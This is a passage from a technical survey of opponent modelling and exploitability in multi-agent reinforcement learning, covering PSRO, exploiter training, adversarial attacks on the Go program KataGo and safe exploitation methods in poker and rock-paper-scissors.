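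The growing pool may not be the main reason for FAMOU's lead. FAMOU also plays 20 games against each opponent before confirming a champion, because results from three games were almost unrelated to results from longer tests. In single runs with Gemini, removing this check reduced a combined score for wins and margins from 0.521 to 0.385, while keeping champions out of the pool reduced it to 0.450. FAMOU also used more computation than the other methods for the same number of iterations.

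### New partners in the kitchen

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped develop TAO, later built a test with a much larger gap between training and use. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tests ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with a partner without any agreement in advance. It uses OvercookedV2, a game in which two cooks with a limited view prepare dishes together. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

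The 80 training partners learned to cook by reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed handwritten rules. The test partners came in four families, ranging from one that contributed very little to one that could do nearly all the work. Each stayed the same for 100 episodes, so the learner had plenty of time to adapt.

Jing and colleagues tested three methods that learn from recorded play. Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer on the histories of other agents as they improve from random to skilled play, in the hope that the transformer will keep improving with a new partner. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) predicts an expert's action from a record of play, much like TAO's decoder. An offline version of AMAGO trains on the same data to maximise reward. The table gives average returns.

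| Test | Algorithm Distillation | DPT | AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

In almost every test, returns stayed flat from the first episode to the last. Larger models, longer training and direct information about the partner's actions did not change this. Records of up to 10,000 steps helped a little in some settings.

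The averages combine different results from different kitchens. In four of the six familiar ones, Algorithm Distillation and DPT both scored 40 with the most capable partner and 0 with the two least capable. Random actions scored between 35 and 40 with the most capable partner, so that partner evidently needed no help. In the fifth kitchen, Algorithm Distillation averaged 5.5 and DPT 9.1, compared with 0.2 for random actions. But in the sixth, Algorithm Distillation scored −18.0 and DPT −23.4 with the least capable partner, while random actions scored 0.

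Jing and colleagues report that the failures persisted with unseen partners that had learned by reinforcement learning, so the difference between learned and handwritten partners does not fully explain them. These methods may never have learned to adapt to a partner, in which case a wider pool alone would not help. AlphaExploitem and MAGE may have adapted better because they learned by playing whole matches, so training directly rewarded them for using the record.

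### How demanding the tests were

The cooking test is unusual in measuring how much its new partners differ from the pool. Jing and colleagues compared the actions of learned and handwritten partners and found large differences. In the poker and tic-tac-toe tests, "unseen" means only that the exact policy was absent from training. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who plays rock 55% of the time would count as unseen even if the agent had trained against one who plays it 60% of the time.

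When a few numbers describe an opponent, a designer can directly control how far the test opponents are from the training ones. In *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Moustafa and Dusparic, 2025), two settings determine how fast a rival car drives and how sharply it steers. Both varied between −0.15 and 0.15 in training. The tests used 49 combinations between −0.3 and 0.3, of which 40 were outside the training range. A grid like this can show where performance starts to fall. But the agents that adapted to the rival received its settings as an input, so they did not have to work out how it drives.

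Nearly all the test opponents also kept one policy for the whole match. TAO's opponents switched policies every 50 episodes, and one unseen player in the AlphaExploitem test switched every 50 hands between playing as a maniac and always folding. These switches happened on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the agent did. AlphaExploitem trained against earlier versions of itself that adapt from their own records, but its handmade test opponents did not learn. Caen and colleagues leave opponents who change strategy during a match to future work.

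No test included an opponent trained to beat the finished agent. Murgoci et al. and Caen et al. tested their agents against equilibrium play, and both found small losses in Leduc. This is a weak check because an equilibrium player doesn't look for mistakes. A stricter check is to train a challenger against the finished agent, as Littman did in his soccer game. For an adaptive agent, that would mean fixing its weights but letting it keep using its record of past play, so that the challenger could learn to mislead the agent.

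The nearest thing to a hostile opponent appears in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027), which studies when predicting an opponent's goals helps. Two players with a limited view compete for food in a maze. A transformer predicts where the opponent is heading, and the learner uses the prediction to choose its moves. The learner trained against a single opponent, which usually heads for the nearest food. The table shows how many more of the seven pieces of food the learner collected with the prediction than without it, in the settings where training was stable.

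| Opponent | Short view | Longer view |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the nearest food (seen) | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Heads for random food (unseen) | +0.31 | +0.52 |
| Tracks the learner (unseen) | +0.12 | +0.02 |

The advantage carried over to another food-seeker, although the transformer had already met that style in preliminary training. It almost vanished against the tracker, which uses both players' positions to go to the food nearest the learner. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a food-seeker's destination is new information, while the tracker's depends on where the learner is going, which is not new to the learner. With only three runs per setting, the smaller differences are uncertain. The tracker is also a poor competitor, since it loses about 2.2 pieces of food for each one it denies the learner. An opponent trained to win would probably do the same damage while losing less food.

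## Can adversarially generated opponents cover the shifts that matter?

In a game, the equivalent of the hardest task is an opponent trained to beat the current learner. A designer can add that opponent to the pool, retrain the learner and repeat. The standard form of this procedure, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games if every new opponent is a true best response. In practice the new opponents are only approximate best responses, and results vary. In a simple guessing game, six rounds cut the exploitability of a meta-learned update rule by more than half. In Go, after nine rounds of attack and repair, a superhuman program still lost most of its games to a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

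### Adding one best response at a time

TR-MAML reweights a fixed list of tasks, and AR-MAML generates tasks by adjusting a few numbers. PSRO, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, adds whole policies. It keeps a pool of policies for each player, and each round has four steps:

1. Play the policies in one pool against those in the other and record the average payoffs.
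2. Use this payoff table to compute a mixture of policies for each player, such as an equilibrium of the game restricted to the pools.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the pools.

The opponent's mixture stays fixed during step 3, so any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training. In rock-paper-scissors, if both pools start with "always rock", PSRO with exact best responses runs as follows.

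| Pool | Equilibrium within the pool | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Uniform | None gains anything | 0 |

Adding paper fixes the weakness of "always rock", but the learner remains exactly as exploitable, now by a different move. Its exploitability falls only in the last round.

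The mixture in step 2 determines whether the process ends. If it contained only the newest policy, training would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. With an equilibrium mixture, PSRO becomes an older algorithm called double oracle. This algorithm must stop in a finite game, because each round either adds a new policy or shows that no policy gains anything against the current mixture. Lanctot and colleagues point out that it may have to add every policy first, as it does here. They also recommend giving every policy in the pool some probability, since a response to an exact equilibrium is not trained in situations that the equilibrium avoids.

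The guarantee is harder to use with neural networks. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that PSRO still converges as long as it keeps adding new policies for each player, but this could take any number of rounds. According to *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022), reinforcement learning needs a lot of data to train each response and may not find a good one. Filling in the payoff table also takes a lot of computation. When two pools of 100 policies each gain one member, there are 201 new pairings to play, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the main use of computing time. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that the guarantees no longer hold in games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum.

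Even so, a growing pool of opponents can make policies depend much less on the particular opponent they trained with. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents in laser tag, then paired agents from separate runs of the same training. With independent learning, average return fell by 34% on a small map and 72% on a larger one. With a parallel approximation of PSRO, it fell by 5.5% and 15%.

In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell quickly and then levelled off, while that of another method, neural fictitious self-play, eventually fell lower. But PSRO earned more against fixed players, and Lanctot and colleagues suggest that its policies had learned to recognise an opponent's flaws during play.

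### Opponents that stay hard after adaptation

A policy in a PSRO pool need not adapt to the player it meets. A learner that does adapt needs practice against opponents who are still difficult afterwards. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, generate such opponents for a MAML-style learner. Write J(θ, φ) for the learner's return when it plays with weights θ against an opponent with weights φ, and θ′ for the learner's weights after a MAML step against that opponent. The learner trains θ to maximise J(θ′, φ) on average over the pool. A "hard" opponent does the reverse:

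minimise over φ: J(θ′, φ)

Each training round produces one hard opponent and then up to four others that differ from it and from each other. These try to maximise

return against the learner + 0.8 · distance to the most similar opponent in the new group

The distance compares records of whole games, including the situations reached and the actions taken. Without it, the generated poker players all had similar styles.

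Wu and colleagues tested L2E in Leduc poker against five opponents, allowing three gradient steps to adapt to each. The table shows average returns. "Rocks" bets according to the strength of its hand, and the oracle can see the learner's cards. The MAML learner trained on handmade and randomly generated opponents.

| Method | Random | Always calls | Rocks | Near-equilibrium | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
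| L2E | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.38 | −0.03 | −1.15 |
| MAML | 1.27 | −0.23 | −1.42 | −0.77 | −2.93 |
| Ordinary pretraining | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.70 | −0.61 | −1.32 |
| No training | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.68 | −0.74 | −1.90 |

L2E does best against every opponent except the random player. MAML does worse than an untrained policy against the other four. The two methods adapt in much the same way, so the choice of training opponents seems to matter more here than the adaptation method. In a larger, 24-card version of the game, L2E was the only method to make a profit against a player who always raises (0.68, compared with −2.02 for MAML).

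Wu and colleagues tested the two kinds of generated opponent in a simple soccer game by removing each in turn. The hard opponents mainly made adaptation more stable, while the diverse ones raised performance.

The hard opponents could be more deceptive. Their update treats the adapted learner as fixed, so an opponent gets no direct credit for misleading the learner during the adaptation games. Each opponent also keeps the same weights before and after the learner adapts, so it cannot play rock during adaptation and scissors afterwards.

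That trick would probably work, because L2E learns a starting policy that changes quickly in response to an opponent, and an opponent who knows this can steer the change. In rock-paper-scissors, the starting policy settled near uniform play but not exactly on it. Against an opponent who always chose rock, it played paper almost every time after three gradient steps. A policy that started at the equilibrium adapted much more slowly.

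### Variety without an attacker

The open-ended framework of Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, puts more weight on variety. Its opponents train against one another and never against the learner that will use them. In each of 25 iterations, a population of six policies plays among itself, and a copy of the strongest opponent replaces the weakest. Each opponent receives the game's reward plus a bonus for behaving recognisably:

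bonus at step t = log q(k | play up to t) − log q(k | play up to t − 1)

Here q is a network that predicts which of the six policies is playing, and k is the one actually playing. A policy gets the bonus when its latest move makes it easier to identify, which pushes the six towards different styles.

The process yields 150 opponents. To choose 30 of them, Jing and colleagues train a response to each, rank the opponents by how well they do against that response, and pick at equal intervals from the ranking, so the pool includes both weak and strong players. Any method that adapts to opponents can train on this pool.

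Jing and colleagues compared their open-ended pool with 30 handwritten opponents and with 30 produced by self-play, using five training methods in a chase game, a foraging game and a cooking game. The test opponents were absent from training and changed policy every ten episodes. In the chase and cooking games, most methods did best against them after training on the open-ended pool. Leaving out either the game reward or the style bonus generally made results worse. Jing and colleagues' own method, a transformer that reads the opponent's recent play, kept improving as the pool grew from 6 to 42 opponents, but some other methods got worse in the chase game.

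These results support training against varied opponents to prepare for unfamiliar ones, but not for hostile ones. The opponents are generated without playing against the learner, so training will expose a weakness specific to how the learner adapts only by accident. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that each generated opponent stays fixed, so their learners may struggle against opponents that learn during the match.

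### Exploiting a learning rule

Lee and colleagues trained exploiters against a learner that keeps learning. DUOS, their update rule for steering other learners, changes the agent's policy after each match. In games with two moves, that policy is a list of five probabilities, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. After ordinary meta-training, DUOS went through six rounds inspired by PSRO:

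1. Freeze the rule and train a new exploiter to maximise its own return over 100 matches. Before each match, the exploiter reads DUOS's current probabilities and then chooses its own.
2. Test the earlier versions of the rule against all the exploiters so far, and find the mixture of exploiters that leaves even the best of those versions with as little as possible.
3. Train the rule against this mixture for 30% of the time. The rest is 30% copies of itself, 25% gradient learners and 15% fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

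Unlike L2E's opponents, an exploiter can give up points early to lead the rule into a bad policy later, because its return covers the whole series.

To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues trained a fresh exploiter against the rule from before the six rounds and against the final one. They subtracted what a reference strategy would have earned against the same rule. The reference was tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and uniform play in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

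| Game | Exploiter's gain before | Exploiter's gain after | Runs in which it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | 10 of 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | 3 of 5 |

A round of matching pennies is worth +1 or −1, so the exploiter's win rate fell from about 69% to about 57%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.114 to +0.057, so there may have been no improvement.

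The benefit in matching pennies extended to opponents outside the pool. DUOS beat three of its six tournament opponents before the six rounds and all six afterwards, including M-FOS and a related method, SHAPER, neither of which it had faced in training.

The remaining 0.144 is hard to interpret. It is pessimistic because the exploiter reads probabilities that a real opponent would have to estimate. But the exploiter is only an approximate best response, and a better one might gain more.

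Outside zero-sum games, making a learner less exploitable can also lower its own payoff. A version of DUOS trained with the same recipe on Chicken had an exploitability of 0.885, while the version trained on the prisoner's dilemma had an exploitability of only 0.020 when it played Chicken. The Chicken-trained version swerves when its opponent refuses to. This gives the opponent 4 points and DUOS 1, whereas a crash gives both 0. By yielding, it earned 2.1 points a round in the tournament, compared with 1.8 for the less exploitable version.

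In Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a small grid, Lee and colleagues used three rounds with two exploiters in each. DUOS still lost to M-FOS by 0.22 points a step and to SHAPER by 0.50. The update rule in this version can only rescale an ordinary gradient step, and it learned to leave the step almost unchanged. More exploiters would probably not have helped, because the rule could do so little in response to them.

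### Beating a superhuman Go program

All the games above are small. In Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, nobody can calculate a best response, but a winning attacker gives a lower bound on how exploitable a program is. Such attackers are called adversarial policies. Gleave and colleagues used them in 2020 against simulated robots, where an attacker could often win by causing small changes in its victim's actions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) used them against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

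KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches possible continuations before each move. The attacker trained against a frozen copy. It could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but could not read the network's weights. The attacker started with random weights and played early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones that searched further.

The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, using 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing and repeated the attack. The new attacker found an unrelated weakness: it could lure KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, which KataGo then allowed it to capture. This "cyclic" attack used less than 14% of KataGo's compute. It won more than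 97% of games at search settings well above human level, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. Human experts learned to carry out the cyclic attack, and it also worked against other superhuman programs.

Self-play trains a learner only against opponents that play like it, so a program that never builds the ring in the way the attacker does gets little practice at defending it. Such weaknesses can persist even though idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium, which should in theory remove them.

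### Nine rounds of repair

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against it. Fine-tuning the original attacker, with 8% of the compute used for the defence, raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. Another attacker found a new weakness in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The developers also added positions from the new attacks to the training data. A further variant of the cyclic attack still beat the resulting May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

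Tseng and colleagues also ran a procedure closer to PSRO. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and the attacker then trained against the new version of KataGo. The table compares the main results. The middle column shows how many positions KataGo examined per move. Its play is superhuman from about 64 positions.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Positions per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute, as a share of KataGo's |
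|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | under 14% |
| December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |

With moderate search, the version of KataGo from each round typically beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier attackers, so it retained its earlier defences. With deep search, the final version was also harder to beat than the original, and the new attacker became less effective with more search.

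But the defence did not protect against close variants of the same attack. All nine attackers exploited a ring of stones, and so did the new one, which had never played the intermediate versions. Their attacks differed in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. To a human, these differences are subtle and every variant is about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, and cyclic attacks beat it too.

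KataGo does not adapt between games, so it would keep losing in the same way. A meta-learner might adapt to the attack after a few losses. The attacker could then train against that adaptation, as DUOS's exploiters do.

### When the rounds converge

Double oracle ends with proof that no policy can gain against the final mixture. When attackers are only approximate, a failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness. In three of the nine Go rounds, the attacker did poorly against the version it was trained to beat, which made those versions look robust. The ninth attacker later beat all three versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

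The number of possible opponents also grows very quickly with the number of rounds when opponents can react to the learner's moves. In one round of rock-paper-scissors, an opponent has three deterministic policies. In two rounds it has 81, because its second move can depend on which of three first moves the learner made. In three rounds it has about 1.6 million. A pool cannot cover these one at a time, so training against each added opponent must also help the learner against opponents nobody has generated. In matching pennies, training against the exploiters did this to some extent, probably because they all punish predictable play, so becoming less predictable helps against all of them. In Go, training against each attacker taught KataGo to handle certain rings of stones but not rings in general.

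More varied attackers might help. In the nine rounds, each attacker started from the one before it, which may have kept the search close to weaknesses already found. L2E's distance term is one way to make new opponents differ from one another, although Wu and colleagues tested it only in small games. Tseng and colleagues name two gaps to close, diversity in training and defences that generalise from fewer examples.

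## How far can an agent adapt to an opponent without becoming exploitable?

Adapting gives an attacker another way to exploit an agent, by influencing what it learns. To exploit an opponent's mistakes, an agent usually has to leave equilibrium play, and in a zero-sum game any other strategy can lose to some opponent. An agent that risks only what its opponent has already given away loses nothing on average, but in rock-paper-scissors this rule never lets it leave uniform play. Agents that accept a small, limited loss can win far more. A program can calculate the limit exactly in small games, but with neural networks it is usually estimated from tests.

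### Predicting the learner

A learner that always counters the most frequent move so far loses every round to an opponent who keeps the same tally. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) shows how to win nearly every round against players who follow several other fixed rules. One rule is to play the best response to the opponent's last move. In rock-paper-scissors, repeating the sequence rock, scissors, paper beats this player every time, because it answers rock with paper, which loses to scissors, then answers scissors with rock, which loses to paper. Another rule is to counter the move the opponent has used least, in the belief that it is overdue.

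Randomising limits the learner's average loss to the exploitability of its probabilities, even against an opponent who knows those probabilities but not which move will come up. Suppose the learner plays paper with probability p and otherwise chooses uniformly among rock, paper and scissors. On average, it gains 0.4p a round against a rock-lover and loses p a round against an opponent who answers with scissors. If every opponent is one of these two types, favouring paper raises the learner's average score only when more than 71% of them are rock-lovers.

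### Feigned play

An opponent can also pretend to be a rock-lover. If the learner plays uniformly until it has strong evidence, the opponent loses nothing on average by favouring rock. Once the learner starts to favour paper, the opponent switches to scissors and wins p a round until the learner notices, and can then start again.

If the learner exploits the opponent from the start, the opponent at least loses points while feigning a weakness. Suppose the learner plays paper for 20 rounds against an opponent pretending to favor rock. It wins about 8 points, having seen about 12 rocks and 4 scissors. If it keeps playing paper until it has seen as many scissors as rocks, the opponent needs 8 rounds of scissors to win the 8 points back. The opponent would lose fewer points during the pretense if it played just enough rock to keep rock ahead of scissors.

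Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that existing ways of exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to deceptive adversaries and to modelling errors.

### Restricted Nash responses

The trade-off between gain and risk depends on which probabilities the learner changes. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, look for the best available trade-off. They suppose that the opponent follows the learner's model of it with probability q, and otherwise plays whatever hurts the learner most. The learner's best strategy σ in this modified game is a restricted Nash response:

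maximise over σ: q · J(σ, model) + (1 − q) · (minimum over π′ of J(σ, π′))

At q = 0 this gives equilibrium play, and at q = 1 it gives the ordinary best response to the model. For any q above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. If one did, its first term would be higher and its second term no lower, so σ would not maximize the objective.

In rock-paper-scissors, the solution against an opponent who favors rock is to play uniformly when q is below 5/9, one-third rock and two-thirds paper when q is between 5/9 and 5/6, and always paper when q is above 5/6.

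| Rock, paper, scissors | Gain against a rock-lover | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 22%, 56%, 22% (extra paper, p = 1/3) | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 33%, 67%, 0% (restricted response) | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.40 | 1 |

The restricted response gains twice as much as the extra-paper strategy for the same risk. The extra-paper strategy makes room for paper by reducing both rock and scissors, and playing less rock weakens the learner's protection against scissors. The restricted response reduces only scissors, which does poorly against an opponent who favors rock.

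Johanson and colleagues tested the idea in two-player limit Texas Hold'em. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed both kinds of response in a simplified game. They chose q so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 in that game, measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, always folding loses 750. The table shows results for four of the programs, but the averages cover all seven and a near-equilibrium player.

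| Target program | Best response against target | Best response, average | Restricted response against target | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The near-equilibrium player averages 56. The best responses average poorly because they lose to most players other than their targets. Restricted responses avoid most of these losses, but they still give up some performance against other players. Excluding its target, the response to A60 averages only 7, while the near-equilibrium player averages 51 against the same opponents.

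Restricted responses also cope better than best responses with small changes in an opponent. S1239 differs from S1399 only in how long its equilibrium calculation ran. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The restricted responses to S1399 and S1239 won 105 and 111, respectively.

### Risking only what the opponent gives away

A restricted response can lose a little in every round, and these losses can add up over a long match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets a stricter standard, requiring the learner to average at least the value of the game over the whole match, whatever the opponent does. The learner can still exploit an opponent who makes gifts. A gift is play that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the learner, so the opponent earns less than it could have guaranteed itself.

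Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, summarise the rule as tracking the profit from the opponent's mistakes and risking at most that amount. Write kₜ for the learner's reserve before round t, σₜ for its strategy, oₜ for the opponent's move and v for the value of the game:

k₁ = 0

exploitability(σₜ) ≤ kₜ

kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + J(σₜ, oₜ) − v

A strategy with exploitability of at most kₜ earns at least v − kₜ on average, so the reserve never falls below zero. After T rounds, the reserve equals the learner's total expected payoff minus Tv, so the learner has averaged at least v a round. This holds against any opponent, even one who knows the rule and makes mistakes on purpose. A deliberate mistake adds to the reserve only if it lowers the opponent's own payoff, and the opponent can never win back more than it lost.

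The learner has to calculate its reserve from J, its payoff averaged over its own random choices, because its actual winnings include luck. Suppose a learner plays the first round of rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random and, if it wins, risks that point by always playing paper in the second. An opponent who knows this plays scissors after losing the first round. The learner wins the first round a third of the time, so it loses a third of a point on average over the two rounds.

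In plain rock-paper-scissors, the opponent cannot give the learner any gifts. Every move earns exactly 0 against uniform play, so even an opponent who always plays rock is playing a best response to it. The reserve therefore stays at 0, and the learner has to keep playing uniformly.

This changes if either player can also pass, which loses half a point to rock, paper or scissors. Uniform play over the original three moves is still an equilibrium, and an opponent who passes against it adds 0.5 to the learner's reserve. The learner can then play rock 25% of the time and paper 75%, a strategy with an exploitability of 0.5. The reserve returns to 0 if the opponent plays scissors, but rises to 1.25 if the opponent plays rock, which lets the learner take a larger risk.

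In poker, an opponent who folds the best possible hand gives the learner a gift, but the learner often does not see the folded cards. It can then safely count only the smallest gift consistent with what it has seen.

### Allowing a fixed total loss

A learner that can risk a small loss can begin to exploit an opponent who plays rock too often without waiting for gifts. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) show in *Best of Both Worlds* that a fixed limit on total losses is enough, however long the match. They point out that Ganzfried and Sandholm do not guarantee how much a safe learner will win, while their own algorithm has guarantees on both losses and winnings.

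In each round, the algorithm follows an ordinary no-regret learner with probability α and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. A no-regret learner's average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy as the match goes on. At first, α is close to zero. When the equilibrium strategy has fallen far enough behind the best fixed strategy, α doubles and the no-regret learner restarts. Each doubling happens only after the agent has won enough to cover the risk of the next phase.

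If the equilibrium strategy uses every move, the learner's expected loss relative to it over the entire match is at most the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in one round, which is 2 points in rock-paper-scissors. Against opponents whose play does not depend on the learner's, the learner falls behind the best fixed strategy by an amount that grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so it eventually wins steadily against an opponent who favors rock.

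Adapting can take a long time. With the algorithm's constants, α starts at 0.7% in a 1,000-round match and would take roughly 1,400 rounds to double for the first time against an opponent who favors rock, so the learner would probably play almost uniformly throughout the match. This version uses only the payoff of the move the learner made. Older algorithms offer similar guarantees when the learner can work out what every move would have earned, as it can in rock-paper-scissors, and they should need less evidence.

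### Checking a strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, limit the loss per hand instead of the total. At set points in a match, their poker agent updates its strategy in four steps:

1. Count the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation, with confidence intervals that stay valid however often the agent checks them.
2. Where an interval lies clearly outside the equilibrium frequency, model the opponent using the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium, which tends to understate the flaw.
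3. Compute restricted responses to this model for several values of q.
4. Calculate the exploitability of each one, and play it only if the result is within a budget.

An inaccurate model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it cannot raise the expected loss above the budget. Li and Huang used 24 opponents in Leduc poker, with 800 hands per match and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match.

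| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted responses within the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Exact best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Playing a best response half the time gained slightly more, but its exploitability was almost 14 times the budget. A best response to a nearly sound player tends to be extreme, and mixing it with equilibrium play reduces its exploitability without removing it.

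Li and Huang also tested an opponent that feigned a weakness. It played with a strong bias until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best response. With a budget, the agent lost 0.009 chips a hand over the match; without one, it lost 1.25. Against an opponent that computed a new best response whenever the agent changed strategy, an agent without a budget lost 1.79 chips a hand.

The confidence intervals make the agent slow to exploit subtle flaws. Of 12 opponents with small biases spread over many decisions, the agent found something to exploit in only one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. The budget applies per hand, so it would permit an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands. Computing the responses and checking exploitability both require going through the whole game tree, which is possible only in small games.

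### Switching between a greedy and a cautious policy

Learned agents can adapt in games too large for these calculations. *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) trains two networks before the match. One learns to summarise opponent policies as short lists of numbers, and the other learns a good response to any such list. During the match, the agent keeps a posterior over the lists and uses it to choose a "greedy" response. An adversarial bandit, an algorithm for repeated choices that makes no assumptions about how the payoffs arise, chooses between the greedy response and a fixed conservative policy.

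Fu and colleagues tested the method in a chase game and in Kuhn poker, where some opponents adapted. They report better results than earlier methods and a better theoretical regret bound than for always using just one of the two policies.

A bandit limits the damage from feigned play by tracking each policy's total payoff and using the greedy policy less when it starts losing. The standard bandit algorithm, Exp3, guarantees that the expected shortfall from the better of two fixed choices grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. If the cautious choice is exact equilibrium play, this bound also limits the loss against an opponent who reacts to the learner. The table compares the limits over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

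| Rule | Highest expected loss, in points |
|---|---|
| Risk only gifts | 0 |
| Müller and colleagues' algorithm | 2 |
| Exp3 choosing between uniform play and a greedy policy | about 200 |
| Restricted response with an exploitability of 1/3 in every round | 333 |
| Always playing a predictable move | 1,000 |

These are worst cases, and the bandit would usually lose much less. But its limit is higher because it commits to the greedy policy sooner than Müller and colleagues' algorithm does.

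*Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) presents an algorithm for games that aren't zero-sum. The algorithm searches for the approach that suits its opponent, but switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome if it finds evidence that the opponent is exploiting it. The switch is meant to leave the opponent no incentive to do so.

### Training against a cautious model of the opponent

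*Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (Shen and How, 2022) uses an idea similar to restricted Nash responses in games with simulated robots. One player controls part of a robot's body and tries to move it forward, while the other controls the rest and tries to move it backward. Before adapting, each player has five policies that trained against the other player's five.

The learner records ten episodes against a new opponent, then trains a model of that opponent to reproduce the recorded actions, behave like the group of training opponents, and beat the learner. The learner trains against this model while the model is being trained. The first goal helps the learner adapt to the new opponent, and the other two stop it from relying on one opponent's habits.

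The test used two opponents, both trained to exploit the learner. The first stayed fixed while the learner adapted to it. The second began as a copy of the first and kept training against the learner. In the table, adaptation measures performance against the fixed opponent, and robustness measures performance against the one that kept training. Training directly against the fixed opponent scores 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness. Training only against the original group scores 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness.

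| Method | Swimmer, adaptation | Swimmer, robustness | Ant, adaptation | Ant, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three goals | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without resembling the group | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without the recorded actions | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Without beating the learner | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The full method achieves at least half of the possible adaptation and keeps most or all of the robustness. Without the second goal, the learner adapts a little better but becomes easier to exploit than a learner trained directly against the fixed opponent. The third goal matters only for the ant.

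These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Shen and How chose the weights of the three goals using results against the same two opponents. The second opponent is also only one attempt to exploit the agent, and a better attacker might win more.

### Search in large games

Milec and colleagues compute restricted responses during play, without solving the whole game first. Their method, ABD, looks a few moves ahead and needs a model of the opponent in advance. Earlier search methods assumed perfect play beyond the moves they searched, so they missed any mistake the opponent would make later.

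In a small game of Battleships, each player hides a one-cell ship on a two-by-two grid, and the opponent always shoots at the top-left cell last, so hiding the ship there wins every game. An earlier method that looked one or two opponent moves ahead scored 0.25, the value of the game, while ABD scored 1.00. Where its search stops, ABD lets each player choose from a few strategies for the rest of the game. In the branch where the opponent follows the model, the model also determines the opponent's moves beyond that point.

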